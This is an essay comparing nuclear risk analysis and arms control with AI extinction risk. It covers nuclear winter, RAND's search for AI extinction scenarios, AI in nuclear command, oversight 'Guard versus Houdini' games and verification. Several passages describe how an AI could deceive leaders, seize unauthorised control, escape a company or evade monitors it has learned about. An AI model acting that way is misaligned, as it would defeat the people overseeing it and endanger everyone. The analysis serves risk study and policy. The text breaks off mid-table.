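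Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a run. It also left out latent heat, the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud, which pushes smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos researchers reported new simulations with different amounts of fuel and said their wind was gentle enough for a firestorm to form. They accepted that the effect of latent heat needed more study.

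Later work has strengthened the critics' case on that last point. Tarshish and Romps concluded in 2022 that simulations without moisture should not be used to study how high a firestorm's smoke rises. But their result applies only if a firestorm forms, and nobody knows how well a modern city would burn. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) combined a model of individual fire plumes with a global model, and its results depended heavily on how much burnable material was assumed. Jehn writes that published estimates range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

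Like AI executives, scientists on both sides of the nuclear winter debate have interests. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that since the 1980s researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. If the cooling after even a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, weapons built for a first strike lose much of their value. The weapons laboratories therefore have a stake in the answer, though Ross adds that the university researchers were not politically neutral either.

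Neither side's work is easy to check. Los Alamos has not made its data and code readily available, according to Jehn, so outsiders cannot reproduce its calculations. Critics have faulted Robock's group for pessimistic assumptions. Many later studies of crops, oceans and ozone also reuse the same few climate simulations, so the papers that predict disaster provide fewer independent confirmations than their number suggests.

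Congress asked the National Academies to review the subject, and their committee published its assessment in June 2025. The committee ran no models, and its task excluded radioactive fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and what they would emit, and in how ecosystems and societies would respond. It asked for a systematic comparison of the two camps' models and did not choose between them.

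The committee also thought that some earlier studies had assumed wars that were too large. It considered states more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. The largest war it proposed for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia and colleagues' worst case. The United Nations panel, whose task does include radiological effects, will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

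### Why billions of deaths fall short of extinction

The dispute over soot matters less to the question of extinction than it seems to, because even the pessimistic calculations leave many people alive. Xia and colleagues studied countries with 6.7 billion inhabitants. If 5.3 billion of them starve and the bombs kill another 360 million, about a billion remain.

Extinction requires killing almost everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 8,000 survivors out of 8 billion, a catastrophe would have to kill more than 999,999 people in every million. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, about 850,000 in every million die.

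The survivors would also be spread unevenly, which makes it harder to kill the last of them. Cooling is most severe in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. In Australia, the simulated wheat harvest falls only slightly or even grows, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both would probably have to cope with large numbers of refugees, but the resulting crowding and hunger would fall far short of human extinction.

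Slower effects could add to the deaths, including increased ultraviolet radiation after soot damages the ozone layer. Xu and colleagues estimate that this radiation would cause up to 75,000 additional skin cancer deaths over a century after a small nuclear war. After a war between the United States and Russia, they expect fewer skin cancer deaths than normal, because the soot would block so much sunlight. Skin cancer would not come close to threatening the species in either case, but nobody has yet worked out the full damage that ultraviolet radiation would do to crops.

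The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly. Indirect extinction is harder to rule out, because most climate simulations stop after 15 to 20 years and no model can predict whether scattered groups without industry or medicine would survive the next pandemic or volcanic winter.

The conclusion also applies only to existing weapons. According to The Debrief, Edward Geist of RAND told a panel that today's weapons could probably not cause human extinction, but that a country could build an arsenal that plausibly might. An AI system that controlled factories might also build such an arsenal, though that would be far harder than launching missiles already in their silos.

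### RAND's search for a scenario

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, is the most direct attempt to join the last two links. Vermeer led the work, joined by an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining what AI could do with nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

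The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the three ways RAND researchers thought AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could deliberately make AI part of its decisions on nuclear use. AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, either with propaganda about an adversary or with false technical signals. Or it could gain unauthorised control, most likely through computer networks. For all three, the researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

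That finding combines two claims. The first is that strict safeguards block AI's access to nuclear weapons for now. The second is that even if those safeguards failed and AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. Vermeer writes that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's farmland.

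The researchers considered the other two means more likely than nuclear weapons to kill everyone. They could not rule out that a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, though something would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. The researchers accepted this as an extinction threat, but they could not see exactly what AI would contribute to it.

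They concluded that an AI system would need four things in any of these scenarios: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. The last is a serious obstacle for now, because an AI system that killed the people who run power stations and data centres would soon shut down.

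In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligence would not be limited to the three methods RAND thought of. It also argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, since seizing control takes far fewer deaths than extinction. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system that had won control in a similar way could then kill everyone by any means, with no time limit.

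The objection is a good one when applied to control. We can learn little from RAND's counts of warheads and survivors about a world in which people have already given in. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, and an AI system would need some equivalent, such as robots or loyal human helpers. Whether it could get them is a question about the first two links, and a physicist who has spent a career on warheads knows no more about those than other well-informed people.

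The Observatory also noted that RAND's full report expresses more concern than Vermeer's article. It reads the report as treating deception and unauthorised control as serious risks that are non-existential only because a single nuclear winter is unlikely to kill everyone. If that reading is right, RAND's reassurance about the nuclear route depends mainly on the fourth link, and the third is much less secure.

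### How AI could enter nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and rules through which a state launches nuclear weapons or holds them back. To keep AI out of it, officials would have to keep AI out of many separate systems. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many more networks and sensors lie outside the official definition.

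The first place AI could enter is the detection of an attack. The World Economic Forum (2018) recounts that on 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was monitoring computers that sifted satellite data when they reported an American missile launch. He correctly decided that it was a false alarm. AI might have detected the error by comparing data from more sensors. It might also have produced an equally false warning that Petrov had less chance of questioning, because he could not have followed how the system reached it.

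AI could also help a leader decide by summarising a crisis and ranking the options. AI Frontiers describes a study at King's College London in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated international crises. The result is a good reason not to ask such models for advice on nuclear war, but it does not show that a president would ask them or follow their advice.

Safeguards are strongest against the most extreme step, letting AI launch nuclear weapons. An American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi, can order a launch. Researchers who examined over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about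 nuclear decisions.

But a human who makes the final decision can still act on a false warning. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports concern among its science advisers that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient. The rules for everything short of a launch also have gaps. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* reports Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that, as far as his organisation can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

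These laws and agreements restrain governments, but they would not stop an AI system that people no longer control. The safeguards that matter against such a system are computer security and the physical steps that people must take before a launch. A nuclear official knows those steps and how the systems connect, but may not know what the latest AI models can break into. An AI security researcher knows what the models can break into, but may not know the launch steps or how the nuclear systems connect.

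The two would have to work together to judge the third link. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a meeting for this kind of exchange in February 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), published by the Federation, summarises the meeting. Participants saw considerable room for policies to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and they also discussed how AI might reduce nuclear danger.

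The commentary in AI Frontiers gives further reasons why governments are unlikely to let AI launch nuclear weapons. No leader, least of all an autocrat, wants to give up the most important decision of their life. Most nuclear targets are also large and chosen in advance, so armed forces do not need AI to launch these weapons as they need it to find moving targets. The commentator thinks the greater danger is that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war themselves.

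AI could make nuclear war more likely by speeding up an arms race in which each side fears falling behind for good. It could also mislead leaders, some of whom have already reacted to fabricated images online and shared them. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and decide how to respond, but AI helps new hypersonic weapons manoeuvre around sensors and defences, which can cut this to less than 10 minutes. The commentary therefore recommends limits on those weapons before further promises about launch authority.

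This argument is convincing about what leaders would choose to do, which nuclear specialists know well. It is weaker on deception and intrusion, because a leader's wish to stay in charge does not protect the data on the leader's screen. The danger it describes also requires no loss of control, so it appears in none of the four links. Someone who worries about AI mainly for this reason has good reason to fear hundreds of millions or even billions of deaths, but much less reason to fear extinction.

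### What a specialist's correction does to the total

An example with invented numbers shows how far nuclear knowledge can change an estimate of extinction risk. Let the chance that people lose control of a capable AI system be 0.16. If they do, let the chance of extinction be 0.03 by nuclear war and 0.03 by all other routes. If we treat the two as mutually exclusive, meaning that they cannot both happen, we can add them:

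0.16 × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.0096, or 0.96 percent

The nuclear figure itself covers the last two links. It might come from a 30 percent chance that the system brings about a full-scale nuclear war and a 10 percent chance that nobody survives one. A specialist in nuclear winter could reply that the research supports nothing like 10 percent, and put the chance at 1 percent instead. The nuclear figure then falls from 0.03 to 0.003:

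0.16 × (0.003 + 0.03) = 0.00528, or about 0.53 percent

The specialist's correction has made the nuclear figure ten times smaller and cut the total by 45 percent. Further work on nuclear war can lower the total only slightly, because even a nuclear figure of zero would leave 0.48 percent. That remainder depends on the 0.16 and on the other routes, about which the specialist has no special knowledge. If an AI researcher then showed that loss of control was twice as likely as we had thought, the total would rise to 1.06 percent, which is higher than before the correction.

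Even the fall to 0.53 percent may be overstated, because the calculation assumes that the other routes stay as likely as before. A system that could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons might turn to a pathogen. It might also combine the two, and RAND's researchers noted that a pathogen would not have to be as lethal if nuclear strikes hit the remaining population centres. If this raised the figure for other routes from 0.03 to 0.04, the total would be 0.69 percent. Estimating that increase would require knowledge of biology and of the system's abilities.

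## What carries over from nuclear risk analysis and arms control

Nuclear specialists have no special knowledge of whether people will lose control of an AI system, but their methods might help those who study the question. Physicists have calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, engineers and social scientists have studied how nuclear weapons nearly went off by mistake, and inspectors have measured stocks of uranium and plutonium. These methods rely on stable physical laws, decades of records and materials that are hard to make, and only some of these exist for AI.

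### Would the air burn?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei in the hot air would fuse and release energy, which would make more nuclei fuse. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Hans Bethe, also on the project, "didn't believe it from the first minute" and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, according to Nautilus.

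Teller later worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Fusion heats the air, but hot electrons radiate energy away, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The fire can therefore spread only if

energy gained from fusion > energy lost as radiation

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the most dangerous values they could justify. They assumed that every close collision caused fusion and that every fusion released as much energy as the most powerful reaction. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to the temperature where the margin was smallest. In that much air, the Compton effect would also drain energy from the electrons.

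The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls this a fairly definitive refutation, but points out that it contains no probability of disaster and no results from which anyone could derive one. The three physicists mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and asked for more research. The publicly available version dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, so it is an imperfect guide to what the scientists knew beforehand.

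The famous number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the Trinity test if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Buck's figure as one in three million. A 2025 paper on AI gives it as three in 100,000, which is 90 times the Scientific American figure.

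Bethe rejected all such figures. After a 1975 letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* repeated the three-in-a-million figure, he replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton never corrected Buck. If so, the number is evidence of how much risk Compton would accept, not of how much there was. With today's population of eight billion, a three-in-a-million chance that everyone dies equals 24,000 expected deaths.

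Physicists made a similar mistake around 2000, when assessing whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven could create hypothetical particles that would consume the Earth. One group calculated upper limits on the risk, including one of about 1 in 10,000, and at first wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew such reassurances after Kent objected. He recommends that people agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, do the research well in advance and involve experts with no stake in the result. AI developers and governments could do all of this without a theory of how AI works.

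### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate a number like Compton's before they build superintelligence. He and three colleagues at MIT named it the Compton constant and defined it as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. In their paper, they give Compton's figure as three in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal.

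As a first step towards measuring the constant, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games. In each, a model they call the Guard tries to catch or contain another they call Houdini. The Guard may have to identify a killer among villagers, judge a debate, find malicious code in a program or stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. The researchers rated the models as chess players are rated, so that

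P(Guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

If the supervisor (Guard) is rated 400 points below the model it oversees (Houdini), it wins about one game in eleven. But a chain of supervisors might do better. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the model that people want to control. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

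Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps when the final model is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. With that number of steps, oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in the debate game, 13.5 percent in the villagers' game, 10.0 percent with malicious code and 9.4 percent in the escape game. The debate result is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

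These results fall far short of a Compton constant. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and a model that acts out an escape in a game may be unable to escape in reality. Today's models are also much stronger than the ones they tested. Even better games would not give AI researchers a known worst case. When Teller and his fellow bomb physicists lacked a measurement, they could use the worst value that physics allowed and still find that the air would not burn. Nobody knows the worst that a more capable AI system could do to its supervisors, and assuming the worst at every uncertain step would give a probability of 100 percent, which is useless as an estimate.

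Developers can still test a particular model. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research, much as the bomb physicists had asked for more work. But GPT-4's failure at these tasks did not guarantee that later models would fail, whereas the properties of nitrogen do not change. The chances of catastrophe that alarmed the public in September 2026 are therefore judgements, not results of a calculation like Teller's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives them as 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher.

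### Hellman's estimates and the value of near misses

Martin Hellman, the cryptographer who signed the CAIS statement, uses probabilistic risk assessment, which relies less on theory and more on history. It divides a catastrophe into a chain of smaller failures and estimates the chance of each. The early failures happen more often than the catastrophe, so engineers can learn from them even if the catastrophe has never happened.

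The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000. Then a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that Concorde's tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as other airliners', and that more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied these first two steps toward the crash could have seen that the perfect safety record was misleading.

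For nuclear war, Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, used a chain of four steps: an event that could start a major crisis over Cuba, the crisis itself, the use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. He counted three such events in 50 years, or 6 percent a year. He gave each event a one in three chance of producing a major crisis, and each crisis a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon:

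0.06 × 0.33 × (0.10 to 0.50) = about 0.002 to 0.01

The chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon after such a crisis is therefore 0.2 to 1 percent a year. The chance of full-scale war by this route is lower because a fourth step has to follow, but crises elsewhere add to the total.

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman prefers a simpler way to estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war. He considers 10 percent almost certainly too high, because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war. A risk of 0.1 percent seems too low to him, because present policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a war. This leaves about 1 percent, by which he means anything from 0.3 to 3 percent.

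Small yearly risks add up. If the risk of nuclear war is p every year, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1 percent a year, the chance over 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5 percent.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 60 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 4.9% |
| 0.3% | 84% | 13.9% |
| 1% | 55% | 39.5% |
| 3% | 16% | 78.2% |
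| 10% | 0.2% | 99.5% |

Sixty years of peace between nuclear powers are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent, but they fit a risk of 0.1 percent very well. Hellman's lower limit therefore depends on the near misses, and people disagree about how close those came to war. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. His national security adviser said one in 100, and another adviser thought there had been no real risk. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* gives arguments for and against treating near misses as evidence that deterrence could fail.

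Some of Hellman's inputs are also very rough. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an order from an American superior that might have led to combat with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50 percent as a first estimate of the chance that the general would have agreed with the order, because one of the two officers thought following it was worth the risk.

Estimates of how often deterrence fails came late to the nuclear field. When Hellman searched the literature in 2008, he found no study that had made one. His proposal for such research eventually led Congress to order a study, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

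AI researchers could copy the method but have little data for it. The break-in at Hugging Face and the milder incidents at other companies are the kind of partial failures that Hellman would use. To calculate a rate from them, researchers would also need to know how many times a model could have escaped but did not.

They would also need the future to resemble the past. Hellman assumes a constant yearly risk, although he thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. But two governments with missiles have confronted each other for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months, so the safe use of one model is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

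AI's record without a catastrophe is also short. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is p, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest yearly risk that keeps this chance at 5 percent or more is 4.4 percent for the 66 years of deterrence that Hellman counts, and 63 percent for three years, a little less than the time since the release of GPT-4. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far therefore rules out only very high yearly risks, even if we ignore how the models have changed.

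Listing the ways an AI system could fail is also difficult. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) explains that a probabilistic risk assessment begins by identifying a system's functions and which of them are essential. Engineers can do this for a reactor because they designed its parts. Hellman admits that the method fits deterrence less well, because crises vary in severity and depend on human decisions, whereas a pump either works or fails. In this respect, AI resembles deterrence more than it resembles a reactor. But Hellman considers it at least as important to use such an analysis to find and repair weak points as to estimate risk, and AI developers could find and repair theirs without knowing any probabilities.

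Engels and colleagues use the same compounding formula for AI. They suppose that people repeatedly have to bring a powerful system under control and that one failure would be permanent. If each new generation of AI carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of still being in control would fall to half after about 6.6 generations. That would take a little over three years at two generations a year, or twice as long at one a year if the risk per generation stayed the same.

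### How safeguards cause accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984, after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. Complex interactions mean that parts affect each other in ways the system's designers and operators do not foresee, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safeguards can even make an accident more likely, because they add complexity and encourage people to take more risks.

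Other researchers held that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if their leaders put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in a 1993 study of American nuclear weapons. He found many more near misses than people had known about, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to support the optimists.

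One occurred on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. Chuck Maultsby, an American pilot flying a U-2 spy plane, got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet MiG fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to bring him home. The F-102s usually carried conventional missiles, but the Air Force had replaced these with nuclear ones because of the crisis. Sagan, whom Hellman quotes, writes that the only remaining control on these weapons was "the discipline of the individual pilots". If the MiGs had caught up, a single pilot could have started a nuclear war. The MiGs never reached Maultsby or the F-102s.

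About an hour later, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Four days earlier Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that did this, but Kennedy changed his mind.

Perrow's theory fits the Arctic incident well. The Air Force had switched the fighters to nuclear missiles to prepare for war, and it sent them up to protect a pilot. Each measure made some sense, but together they put nuclear weapons close to Soviet fighters on one of the most dangerous days of the crisis. The Anderson case supports the optimists better, because Kennedy used the time to reconsider a plan.

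Paul Scharre applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in 2016, and Matthijs Maas applied it to AI more generally in 2018. In a newer example, the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's safety test of its models' hacking skills created the danger it was meant to measure.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly argues in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age stemmed fundamentally from misperception, poor communication and faulty organisations, not from the bomb itself. AI developers therefore need a safety culture as well as aligned models, though competition gives them reasons to cut corners. Panda also recommends vetting the people who run sensitive AI systems, as the United States does with staff who handle nuclear weapons, though he admits that the American vetting has had lapses.

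Panda wrote the paper for the Federation's February 2026 meeting, where a panellist said that slow human communication can help calm a nuclear crisis. In Perrow's terms, delay makes the system less tightly coupled. Anthropic's trial of waiting 14 days before it uses a much more powerful model to develop the next one could have the same effect if staff use the time to look for problems.

Normal accident theory was not designed for systems that work against their operators, which is an important limitation when people apply it to AI. The pumps and valves Perrow wrote about do not try to defeat safeguards. If two independent monitors each miss one fault in ten, together they will miss one in a hundred. But an AI system that had learned what both monitors look for might evade two almost as easily as one. The theory can still help developers avoid accidents with AI systems that are merely unreliable.

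### What inspectors can count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Plant operators declare what they have. Inspectors weigh and sample it, and they use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

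Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 40. It should have 520. If inspectors find 518, they must decide whether measurement error can explain the missing 2 kilograms. They compare any loss with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms.

Measurement error limits even this system. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error can reach 80 kilograms, enough for ten significant quantities. This is one reason inspectors need the seals and cameras as well as material accounting.

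Panda explains that there was never a single secret of the bomb that governments could keep, because scientists around the world were coming to understand the physics. But nuclear material is unusually easy to control. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a weapon, and one of them belongs to an element that does not occur naturally. Governments also have a monopoly on the material in weapons programmes.

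The components of an AI system differ from those of a nuclear weapon. Chips do the calculations, and software contains the training methods. The model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

| Question | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights | Software and methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, if they know where the chips are | No, because copies can be anywhere | No |
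| Does theft leave a gap? | Yes | Yes | No, the original remains | No |
| How much is dangerous? | Physics sets the scale | Depends on the methods and the time available | Depends on what the model can do | Depends on the chips and data people have |
| Who has it? | Governments, in weapons programmes | Mostly private companies | Developers, and anyone who downloads an open model | Developers, academics and the public |

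Chips are the most like plutonium, and the Future of Life Institute accordingly suggested total computation as a way to define its proposed pause in 2023. But a limit on computation needs constant revision. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer needs about 29,000 chips to reach the limit in 100 days. If researchers then find a method that needs only a tenth of the computation, 2,900 chips can produce an equally capable model in the same time, and the run stays far below the limit. Panda likewise argues that data, training methods and system design affect how dangerous a given amount of computation is.

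Model weights are even harder to control. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a plant with 8 kilograms less, but copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors would have to rely on computer security rather than material accounting, monitoring who can access the file and what data leaves the building.

### The case against an IAEA for AI

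Despite these differences, politicians and executives soon proposed modeling AI oversight on nuclear institutions. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, while Sam Altman suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The commission is a national agency that licenses and supervises nuclear plants, and a government could create one for AI without a treaty, whereas the IAEA relies on states to admit foreign inspectors.

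The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations, who doubted that anyone could build a complete equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI. Governments developed nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI for commercial reasons. Companies are spending more than $400 billion on AI data centres, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project. Participants also found that policymakers often do not know enough about AI models to write precise rules, and that AI developers often do not understand nuclear operations.

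The Federation's report, published in March 2026, therefore recommends smaller steps: clear limits on the most dangerous uses, tests designed for each use, incident reports and regular exchanges between AI and nuclear experts. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the report, has called for global governance of AI, so its funding is unlikely to have caused the participants' doubts about an IAEA model.

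Panda points out that an AI treaty would need an exchange like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would be difficult to arrange. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament. An AI treaty would need terms acceptable to countries that have advanced AI, countries that are close to it and countries that have none. Access to useful AI might be part of the exchange, but a model that helps a country's doctors and engineers might also help its hackers.

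Distrust is a further obstacle. NIPP (2026), a publication of an American nuclear-policy institute, argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the rules, and compares this to Soviet conduct during the Cold War. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that China intends this. If it does, that counts only against agreements that nobody can verify, and it is a reason to invest in verification.

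The Cold War offers one model for monitoring compliance with an AI agreement. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes how the superpowers monitored each other under the SALT strategic arms agreements with satellites and other "national technical means", without relying much on inspections. This worked because missile silos are large and do not move. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Josephine Schwab, in research for a disarmament centre at Uppsala University, also identifies the lack of adequate physical inspection as a difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

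States may not recognise a breakthrough when it happens. Panda recalls that American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether they came from a weapons test, and President Truman appears to have doubted for years that the Soviets had the bomb. A company that trained a superintelligent system would leave no such trace in the air.

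Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack likened AI to nuclear winter in a 2024 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They expect AI's harms to spread through global systems in uncertain and complex ways. Their examples are AI-generated disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that damage democratic debate. According to CISAC, they think comparing AI to a sudden attack draws on early Cold War thinking and ignores what people later learned about nuclear danger.

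If they are right, an IAEA for AI would watch for the wrong thing. IAEA inspectors look for diverted nuclear material, but many small changes to how people get their news involve no comparable event. Governments would do better to study how such harms build up, as climate scientists study how soot from a nuclear war would affect harvests. The comparison with nuclear winter is less useful for loss of control, which could begin with a single system at one company. Nuclear winter also begins with a nuclear war, so preventing it still requires preventing the attack.

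Arms control is struggling even for nuclear weapons. Eoin McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that people are looking to nuclear treaties as inspiration for AI after several of those treaties have collapsed. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has since expired. Inspection can still be useful, but even good verification can't keep a treaty in force when governments no longer want it. The nuclear laureates who asked for shared verification of AI in the Rome Declaration face both the decline of arms control and this limit on what verification can do.

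### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that would not depend on a treaty. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try to build superintelligence alone.

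If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive lead, states have a strong motive to stop a rival from getting it. Iskander Rehman writes for the Modern War Institute that a superintelligent system might defeat cyber defences and disable an enemy's command and control. Sabotage is a more believable threat than nuclear war because it need not kill anyone. For example, the United States and Israel are widely thought to have damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges with a computer virus around 2010.

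Nuclear strategists have objected that the comparison with mutual assured destruction is misleading. Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman and two RAND colleagues, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised it for depending on preventive attack. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. When both sides have it, neither gains by attacking first, so both can wait. A state that relies on sabotage has to attack before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late.

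A simple calculation shows the difference. A state that thinks only of its own losses will attack first if

P(rival is about to gain a decisive lead) × loss if it does > cost of attacking

Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival succeeded and 10 if it sabotaged that rival. It will attack whenever it thinks the rival's probability of success is above 10 percent, so it will often attack rivals who were nowhere near success. If a first strike would bring nuclear retaliation and a loss of 1,000, no probability is high enough to justify it. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres might also bring nuclear retaliation, so a threat to bomb them is less believable than a threat of cyberattack.

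Poor information makes this worse. Under mutual assured destruction, a state mainly needs to know that its rival can retaliate, whereas under the AI version it has to know how close the rival is to superintelligence. Panda's example of 1949 shows how long governments can disagree even about an explosion. Better inspection would help, so this kind of deterrence still needs verification.

### What transfers

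The table sorts these methods by how much of each would work for AI today.

| Nuclear method or institution | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance | Fully | This is a decision about values and needs no theory of AI |
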